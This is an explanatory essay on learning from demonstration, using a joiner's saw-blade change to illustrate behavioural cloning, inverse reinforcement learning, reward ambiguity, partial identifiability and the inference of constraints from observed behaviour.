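# What a learner infers from being shown a job once

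## What does a demonstration show, and what does it leave out?

Learning from demonstration means learning a task by watching someone else do it. People have long learned crafts this way, and engineers now teach robots this way too. A demonstration is one performance of a task that a learner observes. For a robot, it is a recording of a sequence of situations, often with the actions the demonstrator took in them. The recording shows what the demonstrator did but not why, so the learner has to infer her reasons.

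Take a joiner who changes a saw blade once in front of an apprentice. She unplugs the saw, hangs the plug on a hook, undoes the nut, swaps the blade and tightens the nut, drops the old blade in a lidded tin, and sweeps the bench. Tomorrow the apprentice does the job alone, perhaps on another saw. Someone who knows workshops might sort her six steps like this:

| Step | Likeliest reason | Another reason that fits |
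|---|---|---|
| Unplugs the saw | Safety rule | Habit: she unplugs everything |
| Hangs the plug on a hook | Habit | Safety: the plug stays in sight |
| Undoes the nut | Mechanical necessity | None obvious |
| Swaps the blade, tightens the nut | Mechanical necessity | None obvious |
| Drops the old blade in a lidded tin | Courtesy to whoever empties the bin | She saves old blades for sharpening |
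| Sweeps the bench | Courtesy to the next user | Fire safety |

A camera would capture the left-hand column and nothing else.

The safety rules give a possible reason for the hook, which otherwise looks like habit. In the United States, OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, the federal rule on machines that could start up during servicing, generally requires workers to lock or tag the power supply. It exempts plug-in equipment if the worker unplugs it and keeps the plug under exclusive control. In a letter of interpretation, since archived, OSHA (1993) said this means holding the plug, keeping it within arm's reach and in line of sight, or putting a lock or tag on it. LBNL's *cord and plug*, guidance from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, lists a plug-in bandsaw among the machines that qualify, and rules out an instrument whose plug is out of view behind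 a rack. A hook beside the saw may therefore let the joiner work without a lock, but a hook behind a cabinet would not. The Oregon Home Builders Association's *Safe Use of Table Saws* (2026) has a numbered step for where to put the plug, though it specifies the top of the saw table rather than a hook. It also calls for cut-resistant gloves, a rule the joiner's demonstration doesn't show if she works bare-handed.

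The joiner's last step, sweeping up, has a good purpose but uses a bad method. HSENI's *woodworking safety information sheet* (2018), from Northern Ireland's workplace regulator, explains that a clean workshop is less likely to burn or explode. But the British regulator, HSE, tells woodworkers never to sweep up wood dust, because sweeping throws it into the air they breathe, and to use an industrial vacuum cleaner instead. Carpenters and joiners are four times more likely than other UK workers to get asthma from their work with dust. A learner who copies the joiner exactly will also copy the unsafe way of cleaning up.

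The new blade cuts just as well if the saw stays plugged in while it is changed, so a learner who wants only the result, and doesn't understand the job, can drop the unplugging, which protects their fingers. A learner who copies everything without understanding it keeps that step, but also keeps the hook and the broom, and may look for a hook in a workshop that has none. Psychologists call the copying of visibly unnecessary steps over-imitation.

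### Goals, rules and scores

The joiner's goal is to have a sharp blade firmly fitted. The job also has norms, which are rules about how a task ought to be done that people in a group expect each other to follow, whether or not anyone states them. In a joinery shop, "unplug first" is a norm, and so is leaving the bench clear for the next person.

A constraint expresses a prohibition formally, as a set of situations or actions that the learner must avoid whatever the goal. For the saw, that set might contain every situation in which a hand touches the blade while the saw is plugged in. Some norms don't fit this form directly because they require an action. To make clearing the bench a constraint, for example, an engineer has to restate it as a ban on walking away from an uncleared bench.

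A policy is a rule, usually a trained neural network, for what to do in each situation. In symbols, $\pi(x) = u$, where $x$ is the situation and $u$ the action. A reward function is a numerical description of a goal, giving a score $R(x,u)$ to each situation or action. The worth of a policy is then the total score it can expect to collect,

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(x_t, u_t)\right],$$

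where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. An engineer can write safety into the reward as a penalty for touching a live saw, but a large enough saving of time will then outweigh the penalty. A constraint has no such price.

Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, keep goals, ordered subgoals and constraints apart in a small formal language for robot tasks. In a simplified version of it, the joiner's rule could be

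$$\text{Constrain}(\text{unplugged},\ \text{Seq}(\text{old blade out},\ \text{new blade in},\ \text{nut tight})),$$

which requires the plug to stay out for the whole sequence. It could equally be

$$\text{Seq}(\text{unplugged},\ \text{old blade out},\ \text{new blade in},\ \text{nut tight}),$$

where unplugging is merely the first thing to get done. Her demonstration satisfies both. They come apart only if a colleague pushes the plug back in halfway through: under the constraint the learner must stop, and under the bare sequence it may carry on.

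### Copying the actions or inferring the goal

Machines learn from demonstrations in two main ways. Behavioural cloning means training a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the observed situation, with no model of the goal. As Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, lay it out, the engineer collects demonstrations, picks a type of model with adjustable parameters $\theta$, picks a loss that measures how far the model's actions differ from the demonstrator's, and adjusts $\theta$ to shrink the loss. A common choice is

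$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,u)} \log \pi_\theta(u \mid x),$$

which is small when the policy gives high probability to what the demonstrator did. Nothing in the formula refers to a blade or a finger. It also adds up every recorded moment with equal weight, so two minutes of sweeping contribute far more to the training than the second it takes to pull a plug.

An advantage of cloning, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, is that demonstrations capture behaviour that is hard to specify, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Cloning's standard weakness is distribution shift, a difference between the situations seen in training and those met in use. The shift can come from the world, as when the next saw is a different model, or from the policy's own errors. If a robot sets its spanner slightly askew, the camera image no longer matches anything in the training data, so the next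 action is a worse guess and the errors accumulate. *Physical AI* attributes such failures more to gaps in the data and to training choices than to cloning itself. Even in familiar situations, the policy may depend on the wrong cue, an error researchers call causal confusion.

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the reward function that would make the demonstrated behaviour sensible. In the textbook version, the engineer lists features of the situation, $\phi(x,u)$, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $R = w^{\top}\phi$. The algorithm guesses the weights $w$, works out the best policy for that guess, compares its behaviour with the demonstrator's, and revises. If $\mu(\pi)$ stands for the discounted total of each feature that policy $\pi$ collects on average, the right weights must satisfy

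$$w^{\top}\mu(\pi^{*}) \ \geq\ w^{\top}\mu(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi,$$

where $\pi^{*}$ is the demonstrator's policy. In words, nobody outscores the expert on the expert's own scale.

Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A robot with a cloned policy might learn to turn right at a particular junction, but fail at junctions the expert never visited. A robot that inferred the expert's reward might prefer roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which helps on streets it has never seen. The joiner's apprentice faces a similar test if the next saw runs on a battery. An apprentice who had learned to value having no power at the blade would take the battery out, whereas one who had only copied the movement would reach uselessly for the wall socket.

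*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, a 2022 paper, describes an imitating policy as learning a correlation between situations and actions, and a learned reward as capturing why the behaviour is desirable. Reward learning often falls short of this aim. Setting every weight to zero also satisfies the inequality above, as do many other choices of weights, a problem known as reward ambiguity. The algorithm can also weight only the features on the engineer's list, so if "plug in sight" is missing, it cannot identify that as the reason for the hook.

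### What more demonstrations would supply

More demonstrations would give the apprentice some of what he lacks, such as the chance to see a seized nut or a saw with a different guard. A cloned policy also needs more varied examples, and it learns most from data gathered where it goes wrong. In DAgger, a procedure that Gammelli and colleagues describe, the robot runs its current policy, the expert labels each situation it reached with the action she would have taken, and the engineers retrain the policy on the old and new data together. They repeat this for several rounds. Varied demonstrations can also help the learner understand the reasons for what he sees. If the joiner lays the plug on the table at a second bench, the hook begins to look incidental.

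Other gaps stay open however often she repeats the job. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who teaches a robot to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The teacher concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot then carries the cup upright and uncomfortably close to the laptop. Perhaps the teacher did not mind about the laptop, or perhaps the teacher minded and had no attention to spare. Merker and colleagues model the probability of a demonstration $\tau$ as

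$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\right),$$

where $\phi_i$ measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much the teacher values it, and $\beta_i$ is how consistently the teacher attended to it while demonstrating. Value and attention enter only as a product. When attention is near zero, every possible value fits the recordings equally well, and a thousand more recordings made with the same inattention change nothing.

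Repetition gives a learner one clue about which features matter, because features that a demonstrator works to control vary less between performances than those she neglects. A single demonstration can't provide this clue, since the formula for the variance of $n$ demonstrations divides by $n-1$, which is zero for a single demonstration. Many demonstrations can also mislead. If a joiner uses the same hook every day, the hook never varies, so a hundred recordings from her bench would make it look more important than one recording does.

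Seeing the demonstrator act in different circumstances helps in such cases. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* starts from an established result, that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined. It then proves that, for a class of problems in which the demonstrator acts with some randomness, behaviour in sufficiently different environments fixes the reward up to a constant. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments, and show that a small number of experiments then recovers as much of the reward as is theoretically possible. Their learner can change at will how the world responds to actions. An apprentice cannot, but he can watch the joiner work on a saw wired straight into the wall. If she goes to the isolating switch before touching the nut,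 he learns that her aim was to cut the power.

Even that test relies on her behaviour reflecting what she ought to want. If she sweeps at every bench, no arrangement of benches will show the learner that she should have used a vacuum cleaner.

### Once, but not from nothing

People can pick up a new manual task from one or two demonstrations, as Zandonati and colleagues observe, while behavioural cloning typically needs hundreds or thousands. But this comparison leaves out the apprentice's earlier experience. He has handled nuts, plugs and sharp edges since childhood, and can guess why a person might not want to touch a live saw.

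In one-shot imitation, a robot performs a new task after a single demonstration, usually by drawing on earlier training on other tasks. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *In-Context Learning for Robots* that "one-shot" specifies only the amount of teaching. The demonstration may be used to retrain part of the network, or it may serve as an extra input to a network whose parameters stay fixed. In one of their examples, a packing robot can already grasp every part and needs the demonstration only to establish the order. But earlier training also strengthens familiar ways of continuing a task, which may conflict with what the teacher has just shown.

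How much rests on this background follows from Bayes' rule, which Zandonati and colleagues use to rank candidate explanations of what a demonstrator did. For two rival explanations, $A$ and $B$, and a single demonstration $\tau$, it gives

$$\frac{P(A \mid \tau)}{P(B \mid \tau)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\tau \mid A)}{P(\tau \mid B)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is how plausible $A$ was compared with $B$ before the demonstration, and the second is how much more likely the demonstration is under $A$ than under $B$. If both explanations make the demonstration equally likely, as "unplug first" and "keep it unplugged" do, the second fraction equals 1 and the demonstration doesn't change their relative plausibility. The choice between them then depends on the first fraction, so an apprentice who has once seen a colleague push a stray plug back into its socket will choose differently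 from one who has not.

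## How many goals fit the same demonstration?

If the apprentice assumes only that each of the joiner's six steps is either compulsory or optional, the job has $2^6 = 64$ possible readings, from "none of this is compulsory" to "all of it is". One demonstration containing all six steps fits every reading. If the joiner changes another blade the next day without sweeping the bench, and the job still counts as properly done, the apprentice can discard the half of the readings that make sweeping compulsory, leaving 32. He can also use what he already knows about saws. Changing a blade requires undoing the nut and fitting the new blade, and treating those two steps as compulsory would cut the original 64 readings to 16 before she omits anything.

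The order of the steps adds more readings. Even if all six steps are required, the joiner's one sequence fits 4,824 sets of rules about which steps must come before which others. The rules range from sensible (unplug before touching the nut) to pointless (hang up the plug before sweeping).

The number halves only when she leaves a step out. A careful worker never omits a safety step and seldom omits an ingrained habit, so both turn up in almost every performance. Bayes' rule shows how slowly repetition separates them. Say that a compulsory step always appears, while an optional one is missing with probability $h$. After $n$ performances that all include the step, the odds that it is compulsory rather than optional have grown by a factor of

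$$\left(\frac{1}{1-h}\right)^{n}.$$

If the joiner skips her optional courtesies half the time, ten performances in a row that include one multiply the odds that it is compulsory by 1,024. If she skips them once in a hundred times, a hundred such performances multiply the odds by only 2.7. If she never skips them, the factor is exactly 1, and the apprentice can't learn from watching her whether the hook is compulsory.

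### Different scores, same behaviour

A learner that infers a reward function has far more than 64 candidates, since a reward function can put any number on any action in any situation. The emptiest candidate gives every situation the same score. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, in which Ng and Russell (2000) first set out the problem formally, describes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Write the scores of the situations as a column $R$, the probabilities of moving from one situation to another under the demonstrator's policy as a matrix $P_\pi$, and the same probabilities under some other action $u$ as $P_u$. The reward fits her behaviour if

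$$(P_\pi - P_u)\,(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ \geq\ 0 \quad \text{for every action } u.$$

$(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the total score she can expect from each situation onwards, so the condition means that no change of action would take her anywhere better. If every situation scores 1, every total is $1/(1-\gamma)$, the difference is zero, and the condition holds for any behaviour. Unplugging the saw and sawing the bench in half are both optimal under that reward. This assumes the activity never ends. In a job that finishes when the new blade is on, a point per second would reward working slowly, though the all-zero reward would still fit.

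According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose a reward under which the expert beats every alternative by a margin. Constant rewards are still a problem for newer methods. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proposes penalizing any reward that makes an action look optimal when no demonstrator ever took it, then selecting the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be bad. This rules out constant rewards but causes a problem if the learner has seen only one performance. The joiner never laid the plug on the table, so under the penalty doing so would count as a mistake, and the learner would infer that using her hook is required.

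Other changes to the reward are harder to spot. Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the best behaviour as it was. So does potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). It assigns an arbitrary number $\Phi(x)$, the potential, to each situation $x$, and adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)$$

to the score for moving from $x$ to the next situation $x'$.

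Three situations are enough to check this. The saw is plugged in with its old blade, unplugged with its old blade, or fitted with its new blade, which ends the job. The original reward gives 10 points for changing the blade with the power off, 5 for changing it with the power on (after a 5-point deduction for the danger), and 0 for handling the plug. We set $\gamma = 0.9$ and give the three situations potentials of 2, 10 and 0, in that order. In the table, each total is the score for an action plus 0.9 times the best total available afterwards.

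| Situation | Action | Original score | Original total | Shaped score | Shaped total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugged in | Unplug | 0 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Plugged in | Change the blade | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Unplugged | Change the blade | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Unplugged | Plug back in | 0 | 8.1 | −8.2 | −1.9 |

Unplugging first wins by 4 points under both rewards, and changing the blade on an unplugged saw beats plugging it back in by 1.9 under both. Shaping lowers every total in the plugged-in situation by 2 and every total in the unplugged situation by 10. Those are the potentials, and subtracting the same number from all the options can't change which is best. More generally, the added terms cancel along any course of action,

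$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(x_{t+1}) - \Phi(x_t)\right] = -\Phi(x_0),$$

provided the finished job has a potential of zero, so they depend only on where the learner starts.

As descriptions of a person, the two rewards have little in common. The original describes someone who wants a new blade and dislikes danger, while the shaped one describes someone who enjoys pulling out plugs and gets nothing from fitting a blade to an unplugged saw. Yet both people would do the job in the same way. The penalty of 8.2 for plugging the saw back in stops a learner from collecting 7 points again and again by working the plug in and out. Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that scaling and shaping are the only changes guaranteed not to make a different policy optimal, unless the engineer knows something more about the environment.

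### What unlimited demonstrations would settle

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which rewards a learner could tell apart with infinite data. They grouped together all the rewards that would produce the same data. The learner can find the right group but can't tell which reward in it is the true one. This is called partial identifiability.

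How many goals fit depends on the demonstrator. If she is perfectly rational, and her demonstrations include every action that ties for best, the learner can infer only which actions are best in each situation. She would act the same way whether her reward made changing the blade on a live saw slightly worse than unplugging it first or catastrophic.

A demonstrator who makes mistakes reveals more, at least if her mistakes follow a pattern that the learner knows. The usual model is

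$$\pi(u \mid x) \ \propto\ \exp\big(\beta\, Q(x,u)\big),$$

where $Q(x,u)$ is the total she can expect after taking action $u$, as in the table above, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better option. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 4 points means that she unplugs the saw about 55 times for every time she forgets. A gap of 1 point would mean fewer than 3 times. The rate of slips therefore measures how much a slip costs. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited data of this kind fix the reward up to potential shaping and one other change, which moves points between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average score the same. All this extra information comes from the slips, however. One demonstration will seldom contain any, and a careful joiner might not make one in years.

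Recordings of a perfectly rational demonstrator also cover only the situations she gets into. The joiner never finds the plug pushed back in halfway through the job, so her recordings fit any scores in that situation, unless they're so high that she should have gone there on purpose. This is one reason prohibitions are hard to infer from good behaviour.

These are upper limits on what a learner can find out. Skalse and colleagues leave open how much information a small set of demonstrations contains, and they assume the learner has the right model of the demonstrator.

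### When the demonstrator might be irrational

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the learner knows how the demonstrator's goals lead to her actions. They call that link a planner, a function $p$ that turns a reward $R$ into a policy and includes all the person's biases and blind spots. The learner sees only the policy $\pi$ and has to find a planner and a reward for which $p(R) = \pi$. Any reward fits, because it can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour. Here are four explanations of the joiner.

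| Planner | Reward | The joiner, on this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible, with human failings | $R$: a sharp blade and whole fingers | Knows roughly what she is doing |
| The same planner reversed, so that it aims for low scores | $-R$: a blunt blade and injured fingers | Wants to get hurt and keeps failing |
| Fixed habit, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Has no goal |
| Greedy, taking the highest immediate score | 1 point for whatever she in fact does | Wants to go through exactly these motions |

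The second row works because two reversals cancel. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then $(-p)(-R) = p(R)$.

All four joiners change the blade identically, but a robot that set out to advance the joiner's goals would guard her fingers on one reading and try to injure her on another. Showing the apprentice more benches helps with the ordinary kind of reward ambiguity but need not help with this one, since a planner can account for what the joiner does at every bench. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues to show how large the robot's loss could be. Whatever policy the robot adopts, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half of the worst loss that any policy could suffer under any reward.

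Preferring the simplest explanation does little to narrow the choice. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Every explanation that fits must contain enough to generate the joiner's policy. The "fixed habit" explanation adds only a line or two to return that policy every time. The greedy explanation is nearly as short, since it adds only a rule that awards a point for obeying the policy. Both are therefore within a few lines of the shortest possible program. The program for the injury-seeking joiner is only a couple of minus signs longer than the one for the sensible joiner.

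Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer because it has to record how strong each human failing is. For example, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need to include that difference and many others like it. They offer this claim as a conjecture, supported by the observations that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently and that nobody has found a simple method for separating what people want from how poorly they pursue it.

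A good objection to the conjecture is that the "fixed habit" program must also generate the joiner's behaviour. If the shortest way to generate everything she would ever do is to simulate a person with goals and failings, the sensible explanation may be as short as the habit, or slightly shorter. The complexity of human failings doesn't settle this, since the behaviour they produce is complex too. The argument for the conjecture may also prove too much. "The universe began as a complete list of everything that would ever happen, and the laws of nature do nothing" is a short addition to any full description of events, yet physicists do not usually give up on simplicity because of it.

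One answer to the comparison with physics is that a robot acting on the reward needs the program to be divided correctly into planner and reward. Someone who only wants to predict the joiner can ignore that division, and a cloned policy never makes it. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes the same distinction between attributing preferences to people in order to predict them and doing so in order to satisfy them.

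The minus signs are harder to dismiss. Engineers routinely describe the same problem as maximizing a reward or as minimizing a cost, and neither description is simpler in any useful sense. Both are harmless as long as the goal stays paired with the planner it was written for. But a robot will pursue the wrong thing if it extracts the cost, takes it for the goal, and passes it to its own planner, which maximizes. Preferring short programs does little to prevent this, particularly as a program's length depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character long, and their results apply only to "reasonable" languages.

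### How much ordinary assumptions restore

The apprentice assumes that the joiner is roughly competent and wants to keep her fingers, so he never considers that she might want to be injured. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people make such assumptions, and that people must share them, because their judgements of one another's aims often agree. They call these normative assumptions and argue that no amount of observation could have supplied them.

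When the assumptions are true, they remove much of the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if a demonstrator follows the model of random slips described above and her surroundings stay the same, a learner with enough data will find a reward that ranks every possible policy exactly as her true reward does. The remaining ambiguity then makes no practical difference in those surroundings.

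People's mistakes are often systematic, though. Behavioural research suggests that people discount the future hyperbolically, giving a score that arrives $t$ steps from now a weight of $1/(1+kt)$ instead of $\gamma^t$. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the consequences with a gym, taking $k = 1$. Membership costs 1 point, exercising costs 16, and the benefits that follow are worth 30. Before joining, a person values the whole plan at

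$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1,$$

which beats going home for 0. Once she has paid, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, and going home looks better. A person who decides afresh at each step therefore buys the membership and leaves. An observer who assumed ordinary discounting would have to conclude that she likes buying memberships. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, inverse reinforcement learning can't find out enough about such a person's reward to identify the policy that would serve it best, even with unlimited data.

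The joiner's broom may be a similar case. Suppose she sweeps because the vacuum cleaner is at the other end of the workshop and any asthma from the dust is years away. A learner that assumes all mistakes are random will treat a hundred sweepings as strong evidence that she doesn't mind dust. It would have discounted the sweeping if she had done it only now and then, by accident.

So the appeal to ordinary rationality works well for unplugging the saw, where the danger is immediate and most people would agree on the reason, but badly for the dust. Better models of human failings help. Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of the demonstrator caused large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model caused smaller ones. But the paper also cites work by Shah and colleagues, who tried to learn the planner from data and met significant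 practical difficulties.

### When the ambiguity matters

Often it doesn't matter which of these goals the learner infers. If the learner will do the same task in the same surroundings, and can do it as well as the demonstrator, any reward that makes the same actions best is good enough. An apprentice who believed that the joiner earned 7 points for pulling out the plug would still change the blades on her saw exactly as she does.

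The learner has trouble when he can't follow the best policy. Suppose he has three minutes before the workshop closes and must leave something out. The full routine can be best under two different rewards, while under one it is better to skip the sweeping and under the other it is better to skip the unplugging. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that, outside a trivial case with one situation and two actions, a demonstration of perfectly rational behaviour never guarantees that the learner will rank the other policies correctly.

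A change of tools can make a wrong guess about the goal more harmful. Suppose the joiner's spanner grips nine times out of ten. One reward gives 1 point when it grips and takes away 9 when it slips, so the average is $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 9 = 0$. Another gives 0 in both cases. No demonstration with that spanner can show the learner which reward is right. If the learner then gets a worn spanner that slips half the time, using it loses 4 points on average under the first reward, which is a good reason to look for a better spanner, but still averages 0 under the second.

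Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For every action whose possible results have different probabilities in the new surroundings, the learned reward can assign any average score and still fit the old data perfectly. Their proof requires the reward to depend on the action's result. If the reward depends only on the situation and the action, this freedom disappears, but potential shaping remains, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains. Shaping can still mislead in the new surroundings, because the added scores were worked out for the old ones and may no longer cancel.

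Demonstrations in several environments reduce the problem, even when they don't fully identify the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that what a learner infers will transfer if the environments differ enough in how actions lead from one situation to the next.

A learner that has seen one job at one bench lacks that variety and must act on what it has seen. Suppose a robot works at a bench where the only hook is behind a cabinet. It has narrowed the joiner's reasons for hanging up the plug to three: the plug has to stay in sight, it has to hang, or using a hook was only a habit. The table gives invented losses for three actions the robot could take.

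| Action | Plug must stay in sight | Plug must hang up | Only a habit | Worst loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the hook behind the cabinet | 10 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Lay the plug on the saw table | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Leave the job undone | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Most existing methods pick one reward that fits and act as if it were true, according to Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Such a robot might settle on "must hang up" and put the plug out of sight. Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the action whose worst loss, over all the rewards that fit, is smallest. In symbols, the robot picks the action $a$ that achieves

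$$\min_{a}\ \max_{R \,\in\, \text{fitting rewards}} \text{loss}(R, a).$$

Here the safest choice is to leave the job undone, which has a worst-case loss of 2. They call this number the uninformativeness of the data for the purpose at hand. It measures how badly the robot could still do after making the safest choice.

A robot that always chose this way would leave many saws with blunt blades. In a companion paper, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) describe the worst-case rule as potentially too conservative and minimize the average loss instead. Given the numbers in the table, this leads the robot to lay the plug on the saw table. Because a policy's expected total reward is linear in the reward function, the robot can get the same result by averaging the reward functions that fit the demonstration and then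 planning once with the average, which the paper calls the centroid.

The average depends on how the engineer counts the possibilities. If the engineer splits "must hang up" into five variants, one for each height at which the plug might have to hang, and weights all seven readings equally, the average loss for using the hook behind the cabinet falls to 1.7 and the loss for the saw table rises to 2.1, so the robot hides the plug after all. Lazzati and Metelli find a related bias in the standard method, which treats all rewards with scores between −1 and 1 as equally likely. This still makes some policies more likely than others before any demonstration. They construct weightings that remove this bias.

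An average also lets a little saved time outweigh a small chance of a severed finger. Lazzati and Metelli's method can avoid this by limiting the total of some quantity, such as exposure to a live blade, but the engineer has to specify both the quantity and the limit. If even the safest choice has too high a worst-case loss, they advise collecting more feedback or accepting a weaker guarantee. The apprentice can get more feedback by asking the joiner about the hook.

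## Can a learner tell from a demonstration what must not be done?

The apprentice can ask about the hook because he saw the joiner use it. Prohibitions are harder to ask about, since obeying one usually gives an observer nothing to notice. The joiner never touched the blade while the saw was plugged in, but she also never stood on the bench, and only the first omission obviously protects her fingers. To find out which omissions matter, the apprentice has to compare what she did with what she could have done, and look for cases where she passed up an option that would have suited her better.

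Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe an expert choosing between two bridges on the way to a goal. The expert is rewarded for arriving quickly but takes the longer route, over the upper bridge, because there is a lion on the lower one. A learner that has never seen the lion can still infer from this choice that something is wrong with the lower bridge. Inferring rules from behaviour in this way is called constraint inference. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the learner does this by repeatedly training its own policy under the rules it has inferred so far and comparing the results with the expert's behaviour.

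### From a detour to a rule

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) presents an early method, which samples routes that would have scored better than the demonstrator's and infers that each must contain something forbidden. This leaves many candidates for what is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank the candidates by how well each explains the demonstrator's behavior.

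Their learner already knows the task and its reward, such as a point lost for every step walked, but not the rules. It applies the model of random slips from the previous section to whole routes, so the probability of a route $\tau$ with total reward $R(\tau)$ is

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\text{allowed routes}} e^{R(\tau)}.$$

Each extra point makes a route about 2.7 times likelier, and dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constraint $C$ deletes every route that breaks it. $Z$ then shrinks, and the surviving routes all become likelier in proportion. If $C$ deletes the route that the demonstrator took, it can't be right. The best constraint therefore deletes as much probability as possible without deleting any demonstration:

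$$C^{*} = \arg\max_{C}\ P(\text{routes that break } C) \quad \text{such that no demonstration breaks } C.$$

Suppose a flowerbed lies between a garden gate and the front door. Walking across it takes 4 steps and the path around it takes 6. A visitor sees the owner take the path. With one point lost per step,

$$P(\text{path} \mid \text{no rule}) = \frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-4} + e^{-6}} \approx 0.12, \qquad P(\text{path} \mid \text{bed off limits}) = 1.$$

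The owner's walk is about 8.4 times more likely if there is a rule than if there isn't. Scobee and Sastry treat all constraints as equally plausible beforehand, but a visitor with other expectations can use Bayes' rule to combine this ratio with them. The table shows how sure the visitor should be of the rule after one walk, for three layouts of the garden.

| Steps by the path | Steps across the bed | Chance of taking the path with no rule | Belief in the rule, starting from 50% | Belief in the rule, starting from 10% |
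|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0.12 | 89% | 48% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 67% | 18% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.88 | 53% | 11% |

In the bottom row, the path is the quicker route, so the owner would probably have taken it even without a rule. When a rule takes no extra effort to follow, behaviour gives almost no evidence of it. The visitor would have to watch 17 walks along the quick path to get as much evidence as a single detour provides. The difference is even greater if the owner cares more about saving steps. If each step loses the owner 3 points instead of 1, a detour multiplies the odds of a rule by 404, while a walk along the quicker path multiplies them by 1.002.

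In the workshop, then, the strength of the evidence for a rule depends on how much the joiner gives up to follow it, not on how much harm it prevents. Suppose the learner thinks the joiner cares only about time and loses a point every 30 seconds. If she sweeps the bench for two minutes, the odds that a rule forbids leaving it unswept rise about 56-fold. Pulling the saw's plug takes a second, so it only doubles the odds that a rule forbids touching the blade of a live saw. The learner would be much surer of the rule of courtesy than of the safety rule.

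### Forbidding too much

The formula for $C^{*}$ has a useless solution, which is to forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do. Scobee and Sastry avoid it by considering only constraints that rule out a single place, action or feature. Their algorithm adds these one at a time, always choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability. It stops when the next constraint would barely improve the match between predicted and demonstrated routes. This greedy search may not find the best combination, but they prove that it always removes at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

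One algorithm inferred constraints from 100 simulated journeys from the bottom-left corner of a nine-by-nine grid to the bottom-right. It correctly identified several but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Journeys to the right would rarely include that move even if it were allowed, so its absence didn't reveal the ban. In another test, the algorithm first learned the ordinary walking preferences of 16 volunteers from their walks across an empty floor. From their walks around an obstacle, it correctly inferred that there was something in the middle of the floor, but it also marked three clear squares as forbidden.

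Such false alarms become commoner with fewer demonstrations, and a single demonstration is the extreme case. If there is only one recorded route, the improvement from adding a constraint is

$$-\ln(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the share of the remaining probability that the constraint removes. Scobee and Sastry required an improvement of more than 0.1 for their main results, which any constraint achieves if it removes about 10% of the probability. A ban on the flowerbed removes 88% when the bed is the short cut and 12% when it is the long way round. The algorithm would therefore add the ban in both cases, although Bayes' rule with even prior odds gives only 53% in the latter. More demonstrations would correct the mistake. With no rule, about one walk in eight would cross the bed, and one crossing is enough to show that it is allowed.

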